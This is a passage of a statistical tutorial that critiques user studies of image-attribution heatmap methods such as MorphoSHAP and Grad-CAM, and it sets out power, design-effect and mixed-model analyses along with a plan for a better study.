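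The study used 150 photographs, each of a different class. For MorphoSHAP, the researchers left only the highest-ranked shape in each photograph visible. For the other methods, they uncovered the highest-ranked pixels until exactly the same area was visible. Participants saw the masked image beside its heatmap and chose one of four classes or "Not sure". Each person was meant to judge 20 photographs, five with each method, in random order. The researchers call this forward simulation, although participants had to name the object rather than predict the model's output.

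Grad-CAM came first even though MorphoSHAP may have had an advantage. Even with equal areas, MorphoSHAP always showed a complete shape, while the cut-off could leave another method showing only part of an object.

| Method | Correct | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 1.8 points | 88.2% to 95.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 1.9 points | 85.9% to 93.5% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 2.2 points | 81.2% to 90.0% |
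| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% | 2.5 points | 76.7% to 86.5% |

The researchers published the accuracies. The other two columns follow from a standard formula.

### The uncertainty of one accuracy

If researchers repeated a study many times with new participants, the accuracy would vary around some true value. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For an accuracy *p* based on *n* independent answers, it is

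$$SE(p) = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of the results would fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so researchers usually report a range that extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of their result.

The researchers report 976 trials in total but not how many each method received. The table assumes an equal split of 244 trials per method. This can't be exactly right, since no whole number of correct answers out of 244 rounds to 91.7%, but it should be close because each person was supposed to see every method equally often. The formula also treats all answers as independent, although each person gave about 20.

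OpenIntro's *Inference for comparing two proportions*, a textbook chapter, advises using this approach only if each group has at least ten right and ten wrong answers. Grad-CAM's group had about 20 wrong answers, so the condition holds here. It does not hold for VITAL's synthetic images, which got a perfect score on units standing for whole classes. The formula gives a standard error of zero for any perfect score, which wrongly implies that repeating the test could never produce a mistake. The published percentages suggest 42 answers per method in that comparison. Even with no mistakes in 42 answers, the true error rate could be as high as 7%. The runner-up's 92.9% would mean three mistakes, and two equally good methods would differ by that much about a quarter of the time.

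### The uncertainty of a gap

A gap between two methods is less certain than either accuracy, because luck affects both. For two separate sets of answers, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{SE(p_1)^2 + SE(p_2)^2}$$

Accuracy was 4.1 points higher with MorphoSHAP than with ShapBPT, and the standard error of this difference is 3.0 points. The 95% interval runs from −1.7 to 9.9 points, so MorphoSHAP could be much better than ShapBPT or slightly worse.

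The next table does the same for all six pairs. The p-value is how often luck would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two methods were equally good. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Comparison | Gap | 95% interval | p-value | p-value, corrected for six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM over MorphoSHAP | 2.0 points | −3.2 to 7.2 | 0.45 | 1 |
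| Grad-CAM over ShapBPT | 6.1 points | 0.5 to 11.7 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Grad-CAM over PartitionSHAP | 10.1 points | 4.1 to 16.1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| MorphoSHAP over ShapBPT | 4.1 points | −1.7 to 9.9 | 0.17 | 1 |
| MorphoSHAP over PartitionSHAP | 8.1 points | 1.9 to 14.3 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| ShapBPT over PartitionSHAP | 4.0 points | −2.6 to 10.6 | 0.23 | 1 |

Grad-CAM's lead over MorphoSHAP could easily be due to chance, but its true lead could also be as large as 7 points. The researchers write that MorphoSHAP heavily outperformed both ShapBPT and PartitionSHAP, but the data are consistent with it being no better than ShapBPT.

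Checking whether two methods' separate intervals overlap can miss a real difference in accuracy. For example, the intervals for Grad-CAM and ShapBPT overlap between 88.2% and 90.0%, but the interval for the difference in accuracy between the two methods excludes zero.

### What the overall test shows

The researchers did not report tests of the individual pairs. They used an analysis of variance, which asks whether the four accuracies differ more than luck would explain. It produces a ratio called F:

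$$F = \frac{\text{variation between methods}}{\text{variation expected from luck}} = \frac{\frac{n}{3}\sum_j (p_j - \bar{p})^2}{\frac{1}{4}\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)} \approx \frac{0.49}{0.11} \approx 4.4$$

Here *p*<sub>*j*</sub> is the accuracy with method *j*, and the bar marks the average of the four accuracies. If all methods were equally good, F would be about 1 on average and would reach 4.4 less than 1% of the time. The researchers also report an F of 4.4, which supports the assumption of a nearly equal split.

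This is good evidence that at least one method differs from another. The researchers also conclude that MorphoSHAP "significantly improves the users' ability to correctly identify the target class" compared with the other methods. The test can't show this, because F would be the same if the four methods swapped scores. Grad-CAM, one of the other methods, also scored higher than MorphoSHAP. Most of the evidence for a difference comes from PartitionSHAP's poor result. Without PartitionSHAP, F falls to about 2.4, with a p-value of about 0.09.

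Rashid and colleagues had the same problem when they tested ShapBPT. Twenty graduate students each ranked heatmaps from four methods for four images. ShapBPT came first in 41 of the 80 rankings, and an overall test gave a p-value of 0.0002. But in the pairwise tests, ShapBPT was clearly ahead only of PartitionSHAP. The p-values were 0.079 against Grad-CAM and 0.092 against LIME, and Rashid and colleagues call these results "marginally significant".

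### Correcting for six comparisons

Each test has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, so testing every pair of methods raises the chance of at least one false alarm. With four equally good methods, there are six pairs to test, and that chance is about 20%. It would be 26% if the tests were independent, but they share data.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, up to a maximum of 1. *When more precision is worse* (2026), another user study of explanations, used it for all pairwise comparisons. In the MorphoSHAP study, only Grad-CAM's lead over PartitionSHAP remains significant after this correction. MorphoSHAP's lead over PartitionSHAP narrowly misses significance, with a corrected p-value of 0.06.

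Whether that difference reaches significance depends on the choice of correction. Tukey's test, which *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) used to compare types of explanation, would give a p-value between 0.03 and 0.04. However, it assumes that answers vary equally with every method, and they vary more when accuracy is lower. The Bonferroni correction depends on the number of comparisons, and would give 0.03 if the researchers had decided in advance to compare MorphoSHAP only with each of the other three methods. Researchers who choose a correction after seeing the results can therefore choose whether the difference counts as significant. Under any of these corrections, MorphoSHAP's lead over ShapBPT is too small to be established, and it trails Grad-CAM.

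Another common mistake is to infer that one method is better than another by comparing their separate p-values. Gelman (2005), in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, warns that the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one may itself be noise. Without a correction, MorphoSHAP is significantly better than PartitionSHAP and ShapBPT is not, but a direct comparison of MorphoSHAP with ShapBPT has a p-value of 0.17. Colin and colleagues' results on leaves can mislead in the same way, because Integrated Gradients (83.4% accuracy) significantly improved predictions and Grad-CAM (82.6%) did not.

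### Speed, preference and missing details

The researchers also write that participants decided fastest with MorphoSHAP, with a median of 6.78 seconds per image, and that it imposed the lowest cognitive load. Their test does not support a difference in speed, because its F was 0.4, which means the methods' average times differed less than expected by chance. Decision time is also only an indirect sign of mental effort.

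After each guess, participants saw the whole photograph, its label and all four heatmaps, and picked the one or two heatmaps that best explained the class. MorphoSHAP received 60.1% of the choices, ShapBPT 24.6% and Grad-CAM 15.2%. The researchers describe these figures as shares of trials, but they add up to 99.9% even though participants could pick two heatmaps, so they are more likely to be shares of all choices. PartitionSHAP would then have received almost none.

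People guessed at least as well with Grad-CAM but strongly preferred MorphoSHAP's heatmaps. The instructions to avoid highlights "so broad that they became uninformative" may have contributed to this preference, because Grad-CAM produces broad, blurry highlights. Preference and performance also differed in other studies. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, people who preferred maps of important features did not perform best with them. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), explanations that people could act on improved their scores, but questionnaires showed no advantage over empty explanations or no explanation.

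No participants in the MorphoSHAP study saw a random region of the same area, so the scores show only how the methods compare with each other, not how much any of them helped.

The number of participants is also unclear. The main text gives 43 and the appendix 42. At 20 photographs each, that would make 860 or 840 trials, not 976, which isn't a multiple of 20. Perhaps some people took the survey more than once. The researchers seem to have analysed 976 answers, because 860 with the same accuracies would give an F of about 3.9. Of the 128 papers with human studies that Suh and colleagues identified, 13 gave no number of participants and three gave only an approximate one.

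### How many answers a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference if a difference of a given size exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. For a comparison of two accuracies, the number of independent answers needed per method is roughly

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The first number sets the threshold for significance, and the second provides the 80% power.

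| True accuracies | Gap | Answers needed per method |
|---|---|---|
| 91.7% and 89.7% | 2.0 points | about 3,300 |
| 89.7% and 85.6% | 4.1 points | about 1,000 |
| 70% and 60% | 10 points | about 350 |

Because the formula squares the gap, detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many answers. With five answers per person and method, as in the MorphoSHAP study, detecting the 2-point gap would take about 660 people. Correcting for six comparisons would increase every figure in the table by more than half.

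With 244 answers per method, the study had only about a 28% chance of detecting a 4.1-point gap between MorphoSHAP and ShapBPT. The gap would have to be about 8 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The study's failure to find a difference is therefore weak evidence about whether the two methods differ.

Few researchers in this field report such calculations. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies from 2012 to 2022. Of the 126 that were purely quantitative, 111 reported no power analysis. Studies that gave some justification for their sample size tended to be larger. Doing the calculation may encourage researchers to recruit more people, or careful researchers may be more likely to do both.

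Zimmermann and colleagues' comparison of nine networks was an exception, as is the more recent *Explanation Navigator* (2026). *Explanation Navigator* planned six groups and calculated that each needed about 53 people, or 318 in total. It recruited 320 and kept 316 after attention checks. The calculation assumed a "medium" effect, which is a statistical convention. It would be more informative to start from the smallest gap in accuracy that would matter to a user, and then work out how many answers are needed to detect it.

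### Little room at the top

A ceiling effect occurs when a task is so easy that good and very good methods both score near 100%. People in the MorphoSHAP study were right 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM, so even a perfect method could have beaten it by only 8.3 percentage points.

A difference in accuracy can shrink when people get nearly every answer right. *Electrophysiological Correlates of the Effect of Task Difficulty on Inhibition of Return* reports an attention experiment in which a cue changed accuracy by 3.0 points on a task of medium difficulty, where people were right 86.7% of the time, but by only 0.5 points on an easy version, where they were right 97.4% of the time. This ceiling is probably not the only reason the difference shrank, because it was also small, at 0.9 points, on a hard version with 74.6% accuracy.

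Percentage points can also understate differences when accuracy is high. Going from 90% to 95% halves the number of mistakes. It raises the odds (right answers per wrong one) from 9 to 19, and the same proportional increase would take a method from 50% to 68%. With PartitionSHAP, people's accuracy was 10.1 points lower than with Grad-CAM, but they made more than twice as many mistakes.

For this reason, statisticians often analyse right and wrong answers with a mixed logit model, which works with the logarithm of the odds:

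$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \text{effect of the method} + \text{ability of the person}$$

The mixed logit model can't predict an accuracy above 100%. *Mirror symmetry and aging*, a study of how people perceive symmetry, points out that an analysis of variance can produce intervals that go above 100%. The mixed logit model also allows for some people being better guessers than others. *Explanation Navigator* used a model of this kind to analyze accuracy.

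Statistical analysis cannot recover a difference between methods that an easy task has hidden, so it is better to make the task harder. Researchers can use more similar distractors or uncover less of the photograph, since Biessmann and Refiano found that large visible areas hid the differences between methods. In the MorphoSHAP study, the plain descriptions may have made some trials easy. If only one option was labelled "(Dog)", a glimpse of fur would have been enough to identify it. A task can also be too hard, because methods produce similar accuracy when participants are guessing at random.

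### Comparing a method with chance

Testing one method against the chance level is simpler, because chance is a known number with no uncertainty of its own. If *p*<sub>0</sub> is the chance level, researchers calculate

$$z = \frac{p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

and usually treat a *z* above 1.96 as significant. PartitionSHAP, the worst method in the MorphoSHAP study, has a *z* of about 20 against a chance level of 25%. Every method in that study therefore beat guessing easily, which is a very low bar for pictures that show part of the object.

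The test is more useful when scores are low. Samuel and colleagues asked people to pick the right saliency map out of four, possibly with only about 60 answers per method. At that sample size, a method needs to score about 36% to be significantly above the 25% chance level. Grad-CAM did (43.9%), while contrastive Excitation Backprop narrowly didn't (35.8%), and neither did the other seven methods. But Grad-CAM's lead over contrastive Excitation Backprop is only 8.1 points, with a standard error of about 9, so the two methods' scores don't differ significantly even though only one beat chance.

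Researchers can also use mixed logit models to test whether accuracy is above chance. In *Flexibility in data interpretation*, a study of how people read data in different formats, accuracy ranged from 63.3% to 74.0% across three tasks, and the test confirmed that it was above the 50% chance level in all three.

### The same people or different people

In a between-participants study, each person sees only one method, so one group may do better simply because it contains better guessers. In a within-participants study, each person sees every method, and differences in general ability largely cancel out. If *N* people each get an accuracy score with two methods, the standard error of the average difference is

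$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\,r\,s_1 s_2}{N}}$$

where *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> are the standard deviations of people's scores with each method, and *r* is the correlation between the two sets of scores. Suppose both standard deviations are 15 points and the correlation is 0.5. With 40 people who see both methods, the standard error is 2.4 points. With two separate groups of 40, it is 3.4 points, even though the study needs twice as many people.

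The MorphoSHAP study compared methods within participants, but this probably added little precision. Five answers are a very rough measure of how well someone does with a method, so most of the noise comes from individual answers rather than differences between people.

The drawback of a within-participants study is that people can apply what they learn from one method to the next. Participants in the MorphoSHAP study saw the right answer and all four heatmaps after every guess, so they could use Grad-CAM's heatmaps to get better at reading MorphoSHAP's. Random order spreads this learning evenly across the methods, but the learning may still make their accuracies more similar than if each participant had used only one method.

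### Why small studies overstate differences

In a small study, only a large measured gap can be significant, so if the true gap is small, any significant result will overstate it. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) describes it as a fallacy to conclude that an effect must be strong because it reached significance in a small study.

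Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, measure this with an exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the significant results a study design would produce, divided by the true effect. They also calculate how often a significant result would point in the wrong direction. The next table applies their method to a gap with a standard error of 3 points, which is typical of the MorphoSHAP study.

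| True gap | Power | Average overstatement of significant results | Significant results in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 10% | 3.6 times | 4% |
| 3 points | 17% | 2.5 times | 1% |
| 6 points | about 50% | 1.4 times | almost none |
| 8.4 points | 80% | 1.1 times | almost none |

Gelman and Carlin give the example of a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but other research suggests that any true difference is well under 1 percentage point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from that survey would overstate it eightfold on average and have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction.

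Many guessing studies are much smaller than that. In the pilot for *Keeping Parts Honest*, each method had 99 trials in the four-option task, so the standard error of the gap between two methods was about 7 points, and a gap had to be at least about 14 points to be significant. If the true gap between the new method and Grad-CAM were the 3 points that the pilot found, any significant result would have been more than four times the true gap. Clinical trials can have the same problem. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimated that a collection of them had a median power of only 13%, and at that power significant results overstate the effect by a factor of about 2.9.

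*The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) points out that correcting for multiple comparisons makes the exaggeration worse, because a stricter threshold lowers power. With six comparisons, MorphoSHAP would have needed a lead of about 8.3 points over PartitionSHAP to reach significance, instead of 6.2. The correction reduces false alarms, but the gaps that remain significant are more likely to be overestimates. Publishing every comparison with its interval, significant or not, avoids this selection.

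Some statisticians doubt that exaggeration ratios are the right tool. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* agrees that selecting significant results inflates effects, but recommends other measures, such as the smallest effect that could have reached significance in the study. Lakens (2025), one of its authors, makes a similar case in his post *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*. Gelman replied below the post that researchers should analyse what a design can detect before almost any study, and that power calculations alone can mislead. The exaggeration ratio depends on a guess about the true effect, and a sceptic can make almost any result look inflated by guessing low. The smallest significant effect is about twice the standard error of the difference, so calculating it doesn't require such a guess.

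Researchers planning a follow-up study would need about 290 answers per method for 80% power if MorphoSHAP's true lead over PartitionSHAP were the observed 8.1 points. If the true lead were half as large, they would need more than 1,000 per method.

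## Which people and which images were sampled

A sample-size calculation that gives 1,000 answers per method assumes the answers are independent. In most guessing studies, though, the same people answer dozens of times about the same few dozen photographs. Someone who misreads one heatmap will probably misread the next, and a photograph that confuses one person will probably confuse others, so 1,000 of these answers provide less information than 1,000 independent ones.

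### Thirty answers from one person

Suppose 200 people each give 30 answers, which makes 6,000, as in the study by Bilgiç and colleagues. If σ² is the variance of a single answer and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person, the average of one person's *m* answers has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\big[\,1 + (m-1)\rho\,\big]$$

For independent answers the variance would be σ²/*m*, so the term in square brackets is the factor by which the correlation increases it. Statisticians call this factor the design effect. With 30 answers per person and a correlation of 0.1, it is

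$$1 + (30-1) \times 0.1 = 3.9$$

The 6,000 answers therefore count as about 1,540 independent answers (6,000 / 3.9). If people are right 60% of the time, the standard error of that accuracy is about 1.2 percentage points instead of 0.6.

At 60% accuracy, even a correlation of 0.1 means that people's true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 15 points. That is plausible, since scores in *HIVE* had a standard deviation of 19.8 points, although some of that spread was due to chance.

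Each additional question put to the same person adds less information. At this correlation, one person's 30 answers count as 7.7 independent ones, 60 answers count as 8.7, and the total can't exceed 10 however many questions the person answers. The 60 guesses in each row of the *MultiViz* results came from only three people, so they would count as about 21.

### Comparing methods within each person

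The loss is smaller in a within-participants study, where everyone sees both conditions, because differences in general ability largely cancel out. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017), a guide to designing psychology experiments, distinguishes differences in people's average performance from differences in how they respond to a condition. In a within-participants study, only differences in response make the estimated gap between conditions less certain.

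The next table shows the effect for two methods, using the same 200 people, 6,000 answers and correlation of 0.1.

| Design | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|
| All answers treated as independent | 1.3 points |
| Two separate groups of 100 people | 2.5 points |
| Everyone sees both methods, and the gap varies little between people (standard deviation 5 points) | 1.3 points |
| Everyone sees both methods, and the gap varies a lot (standard deviation 15 points) | 1.6 points |

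The formula that assumes independent answers is badly wrong when a different group of people sees each method. It is about right when everyone sees both methods and the better method helps most people to a similar degree.

### A hundred answers about one photograph

Answers about the same photograph are also correlated, and studies often have more answers per photograph than per person. The next table applies the design effect to photographs, again with a correlation of 0.1. The last column shows how many independent answers would estimate overall accuracy as precisely as all of a study's answers do.

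| Study | People | Photographs | Answers | Answers per photograph | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biessmann and Refiano | 62 | 10 | 18,600 | 1,860 | about 100 |
| Bilgiç and colleagues | 200 | 50 | 6,000 | 120 | about 470 |
| Müller and colleagues (each experiment) | 24 | 60 | 5,760 | 96 | about 550 |
| Lu and colleagues | about 3,200 | 1,250 | 62,500 | 50 | about 10,600 |

The true correlation may well be higher than 0.1. Judd and colleagues cite a study in which 31 people rated the attractiveness of 60 faces. Differences between faces accounted for 26% of the variation in ratings, and differences between raters for 15%. Guessing an object is a different task, but Samuel and colleagues also found that pandas were much easier to guess than whales.

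Showing every photograph with every method removes differences in difficulty between photographs from the comparison, just as a within-person design removes differences in ability between people. However, which method works better may still depend on the photograph. In the experiments by Müller and colleagues, Grad-CAM did better than XRAI on indoor scenes and worse on objects, so a different mix of photographs would have changed the overall gap between them. Testing more people on the same photographs would not have revealed this.

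### Clark's argument about words

Clark (1973) made this argument about research on language in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. As an invented example, suppose a psychologist compares how fast people read nouns and verbs, using 20 of each. An ordinary statistical test shows whether new readers would probably produce the same difference with the same 40 words, but the psychologist wants to draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general. If the 20 nouns happen to be unusually short, new groups of readers will keep reading them faster, even if nouns in general are no easier to read than verbs.

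The psychologist has treated the words as a fixed factor, as if no other words mattered. Treating them as a random factor means treating them as a sample from a larger set, so that the analysis accounts for chance in which words were picked. Wolsiefer, writing about tests of implicit attitudes, says that if the analysis ignores this chance, the results apply to other people only when researchers use exactly the same stimuli again.

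A fixed factor is appropriate if the items are the only ones of interest, such as the 12 warning icons in a particular car. Researchers who compare attribution methods are rarely interested only in the 50 photographs they used. Wells and Windschitl (1999) use the term "stimulus sampling" for testing several examples of a category, and consider it necessary whenever the examples might differ. The sparse autoencoder study used two units, which is a very small sample.

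### Why more people can't replace more images

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, show that ignoring either sample, the people or the stimuli, can seriously bias a test. Their 2017 guide gives formulas for many designs. In one of them, every person sees every image once, half of the images with each method, and different people see an image with different methods. The formula for that design amounts to

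$$SE_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau_{\text{people}}^2}{P} + \frac{\tau_{\text{images}}^2}{Q} + \frac{4v}{N}}$$

*P* is the number of people, *Q* is the number of images, and *N* is the total number of answers. The two τ terms are the standard deviations of the true gap across people and across images, and *v* is the remaining variance of a single answer.

Adding people reduces the first and last terms but not the middle one. The next table gives the standard error in percentage points, assuming that each person gives ten answers, the gap has a standard deviation of 10 points between people and 20 points between photographs, and *v* is 0.2. With 100 photographs, each person sees a different random ten.

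| People | 10 photographs | 100 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| 500 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| 5,000 | 6.3 | 2.0 |

Fifty people and 100 photographs give a more precise result than 5,000 people and ten photographs.

Statistical power therefore has a limit, no matter how many people take part. Suppose researchers are looking for a gap of half a standard deviation between conditions and use eight images, each shown in only one condition. If differences between images account for 30% of the variance, the formulas of Judd and colleagues imply a power of only about 20%, even with an unlimited number of people. With 32 images and differences between them accounting for 10% of the variance, power can rise to about 99%. Judd and colleagues suspect that many researchers think only the number of people matters. They cite a review of lie-detection experiments that had, on average, 80 participants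 but only 12 people for them to judge.

Ordinary power calculations don't include this ceiling, as the same three researchers pointed out in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants* (2014). In *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* (2015), they also argue that a replication should use new stimuli as well as new people, and often more stimuli than the original.

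A study can use more images without giving each participant more work. If 30 people all judge the same 15 images, the study covers 15 images. If each person gets a different set of 15, it covers 450. A compromise is to split the people into three groups of ten and give each group its own 15 images, for a total of 45.

### A model that includes people and images

The mixed logit model can account for images as well as people. It predicts the probability *p* that person *i* answers correctly about image *j* when the explanation comes from method *k*:

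$$\log \frac{p_{ijk}}{1-p_{ijk}} = \mu_k + a_i + b_j + c_{ik} + d_{jk}$$

- *μ*<sub>*k*</sub> is the level for method *k* with a typical person and a typical image. Researchers compare these levels to find out which method is better.
- *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the general ability of person *i*.
- *b*<sub>*j*</sub> shows how easy image *j* is, whatever the method.
- *c*<sub>*ik*</sub> shows how much better or worse person *i* does with method *k* than their general ability would suggest.
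- *d*<sub>*jk*</sub> shows how well method *k* happens to suit image *j*.

For example, if *μ*<sub>*k*</sub> is 0.4, a typical person has a 60% chance of being right about a typical image. A person with an ability of 1 has an 80% chance on the same image, but only a 60% chance on an image with an ease of −1.

The last four terms are random effects. The model treats the values of each term as random draws from a bell curve centred on zero, and estimates the curve's width. The wider the curve for *d*<sub>*jk*</sub>, the more the gap between methods would change with new images. A model that leaves out *d*<sub>*jk*</sub> repeats the mistake Clark described, even if it includes *b*<sub>*j*</sub>.

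Researchers can write the model in the R package lme4 as `correct ~ method + (method | person) + (method | image)`, with one row of data per answer. Judd and colleagues warn that some published analyses wrongly treat shared stimuli as if each person had a separate set, which ignores differences between the stimuli. They generally recommend including every random effect that the data can support. If the software can't fit the full model, they suggest dropping complicated interactions that are unlikely to matter.

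### The test in the Orthogonal Semantic Projection study

Bilgiç and colleagues tested their correction with an analysis of variance. For accuracy, F was 149.8 for the effect of the correction and 87.1 for the differences between the five attribution methods. Both tests had 1,950 residual degrees of freedom (the number of values analyzed minus the number of averages estimated from them).

The researchers probably calculated each person's average accuracy in each condition, from about three answers, and treated these averages as independent. This is an inference from the 1,950 degrees of freedom. Of the 200 participants, 98% passed the attention check, which leaves 196. Five methods, each with and without the correction, make ten conditions. That gives 196 × 10 = 1,960 averages, and subtracting one for each condition leaves 1,950. The researchers also describe averaging the four answers for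 each heatmap, but the 1,500 heatmaps would have given 1,490 degrees of freedom.

If the inference is right, the test did not account for each person supplying ten of the averages. This may have done little harm because everyone saw every condition, so differences in ability would mostly cancel out. A test comparing each person's scores with and without the correction would have had 195 residual degrees of freedom.

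A more serious problem is that the test had no term for the 50 photographs. The correction may help with some photographs and not others, and the test could not show how much the result depended on which ones were chosen.

Even so, the main result would probably still be significant under a better test. If people were right 50% to 70% of the time, an F of 149.8 implies that the correction raised accuracy by roughly 15 points. If the true improvement varied between photographs with a standard deviation of 30 points, which is a lot, the standard error would be about 4.4 points, and the improvement would still be more than three times the standard error. The result would stop being significant only if the standard deviation exceeded 50 points.

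The result for participants' confidence is less secure. The F for the correction was 38.2, so the result would no longer be significant if the true variance of the improvement were about ten times what the test assumed. The improvement for any single attribution method is also less certain than the overall improvement, because each method had only about 600 answers with the correction and 600 without.

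### How researchers choose images

A mixed model can account for chance differences between randomly drawn images, but not for bias from picking them by hand. Researchers who have worked on a method for months know which photographs produce clean heatmaps, and may favour them without meaning to. The safest approach is to write down a selection rule and have a program draw the images. Bilgiç and colleagues drew their 50 photographs at random from those in two public collections that showed at least two different objects, so their results apply to photographs of that kind.

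Making the images more alike increases statistical power but limits the conclusion to similar images. Judd and colleagues give the example of face researchers who edit out beards and other distinctive features. Similarly, a guessing study that uses only images of large, centred objects can't show how well a method works on cluttered scenes.

Some researchers keep only images that the model classified correctly, which simplifies scoring but can make a method look better than it is. In *HIVE*, people using Grad-CAM found the right bird 71.2% of the time when the model was right and 26.4% when it was wrong. At those rates, if a model were right on 80% of photographs, people's average accuracy would be 62.2% over all the photographs but 71.2% if the model's errors were discarded.

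A study should test every method on the same images or assign images to methods at random. Otherwise, one method may get easier images, as may have happened in Shen and Huang's first experiment.

### Who takes part and who is left out

Researchers should set their exclusion rules in advance, as Zimmermann and colleagues did, because leaving out even a few people can change a result. Suppose two groups of 50 people use equally good methods, and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Removing the five lowest scorers from one group raises its average by about 3 points, which is as large as the standard error of the difference between the two averages. Researchers could easily justify the removal afterwards by saying that those five people weren't trying.

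The attention check can also exclude the wrong people. Bilgiç and colleagues used a heatmap that clearly covered the right object and discarded the answers of anyone who misread it. Some of those people may have been paying attention but unable to read heatmaps, which is a difficulty such a study should measure. Only 2% were excluded, so this could hardly have changed the results, but a check that doesn't involve an explanation, such as an instruction to choose the third option, is generally safer.

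The choice of participants also matters. Crowd workers are cheap and numerous, but they may have done many similar tasks, and they earn more per hour by working faster. Computer science students often already know what a heatmap is. Colleagues may recognise the laboratory's method and want it to perform best. None of these groups is a random sample of the people who will use an explanation.

A study can at least record participants' backgrounds and check whether the results differ between groups. Bilgiç and colleagues recruited people from 21 countries with no entry requirements and reported that the correction helped at every level of education and AI expertise.

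### What reviews of user studies found

In their review of 220 user studies, Peters and Carman found that 194 (88.2%) gave no reason for the number of participants. Of the 150 studies (68.2%) that stated at least one conclusion about people or users in general, 127 did not justify their sample size. Of the 152 studies that tested only laypeople, 107 (70.4%) showed no sign that the researchers had checked whether participants had a technical background.

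The 68.2% figure partly reflects writing style. A paper counted as generalising if it contained one sentence such as "users prefer", even if it was careful everywhere else. The other two figures don't depend on phrasing. The review covered only how researchers sampled people, so it doesn't show how many also drew broad conclusions from a few images.

Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, examined where the participants in 206 studies came from. Of these studies, 99 (48.1%) gave no country or region. Among the 107 that did, 87 (81.3%) tested only people from Western, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, yet 75 (70.1%) drew conclusions about people in general. About 29% of all 206 studies recruited through Mechanical Turk, where most workers live in the United States. About 9% used Prolific, a similar website whose participants were more diverse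 and attentive in earlier comparisons.

The two reviews started from the same search in July 2022, so they must cover largely the same studies and are not independent. It is also unclear how much culture affects guessing tasks. Peters and Carman base their concern on psychological research into how people explain behaviour, and acknowledge that nobody has tested whether it carries over to explanations of AI. People's ability to recognise a dog under a heatmap may vary less between countries than their preferences for one kind of explanation over another.

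Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) reach a similarly critical conclusion in a larger and more recent review of 607 papers, *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*. They report that most of the user studies lacked reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations, which look real but carry no information. They also report that most studies poorly reflected real users and applications.

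### A plan for comparing four methods

Suppose researchers want to know which of four attribution methods best helps people identify the target of a heatmap. They add a control condition in which the heatmap comes from a different photograph but looks equally realistic.

The researchers need 200 photographs, each with at least two labelled objects. A program draws the photographs at random from a public collection, and the researchers keep all of them, whatever the model's output. For each photograph, the program also randomly picks a target, which is either one of the two objects or something absent. The options are the two objects and "None of them". All five conditions use the same targets and colour scale.

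The study has 300 people, and each judges 40 photographs. The program divides the photographs at random into five blocks of 40 and assigns 60 people to each block. Within a block, it assigns 12 people to each of these lists:

| List | Photographs 1–8 | 9–16 | 17–24 | 25–32 | 33–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D | Control |
| 2 | B | C | D | Control | A |
| 3 | C | D | Control | A | B |
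| 4 | D | Control | A | B | C |
| 5 | Control | A | B | C | D |

Each person sees the photographs in random order, never sees the same one twice, and gives eight answers in each condition. Each heatmap receives 12 answers, for a total of 12,000. The researchers reveal the right answers only at the end, so that people can't learn from them. At about seven seconds per guess, as in the *MorphoSHAP* study, each person spends about five minutes guessing.

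Before recruiting anyone, the researchers publish their rules for excluding people, which rely on checks that don't involve a heatmap. They replace each excluded person with someone who gets the same list, and report the results with and without exclusions. They also record each person's country and technical background.

The analysis uses the mixed logit model, with the five conditions in place of the methods. It makes ten comparisons, six between pairs of methods and four between a method and the control. The researchers correct for multiple comparisons across all ten and report every difference in percentage points with its interval. They decide in advance which random effects to drop if the software can't fit the full model.

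If the gap between two methods has a standard deviation of 10 points between people and 20 points between photographs, and *v* is again 0.2, the standard error of the gap is 2.0 points. After the correction, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 7.3 points. A pilot with other photographs would show whether these assumptions are realistic.

With the same 12,000 answers but only 20 photographs, the gap would have to be about 17 points to be detectable. Doubling the number of photographs to 400 would reduce the detectable gap to about 6.3 points. Doubling the number of people to 600 would have the same effect, but would mean paying twice as many participants.
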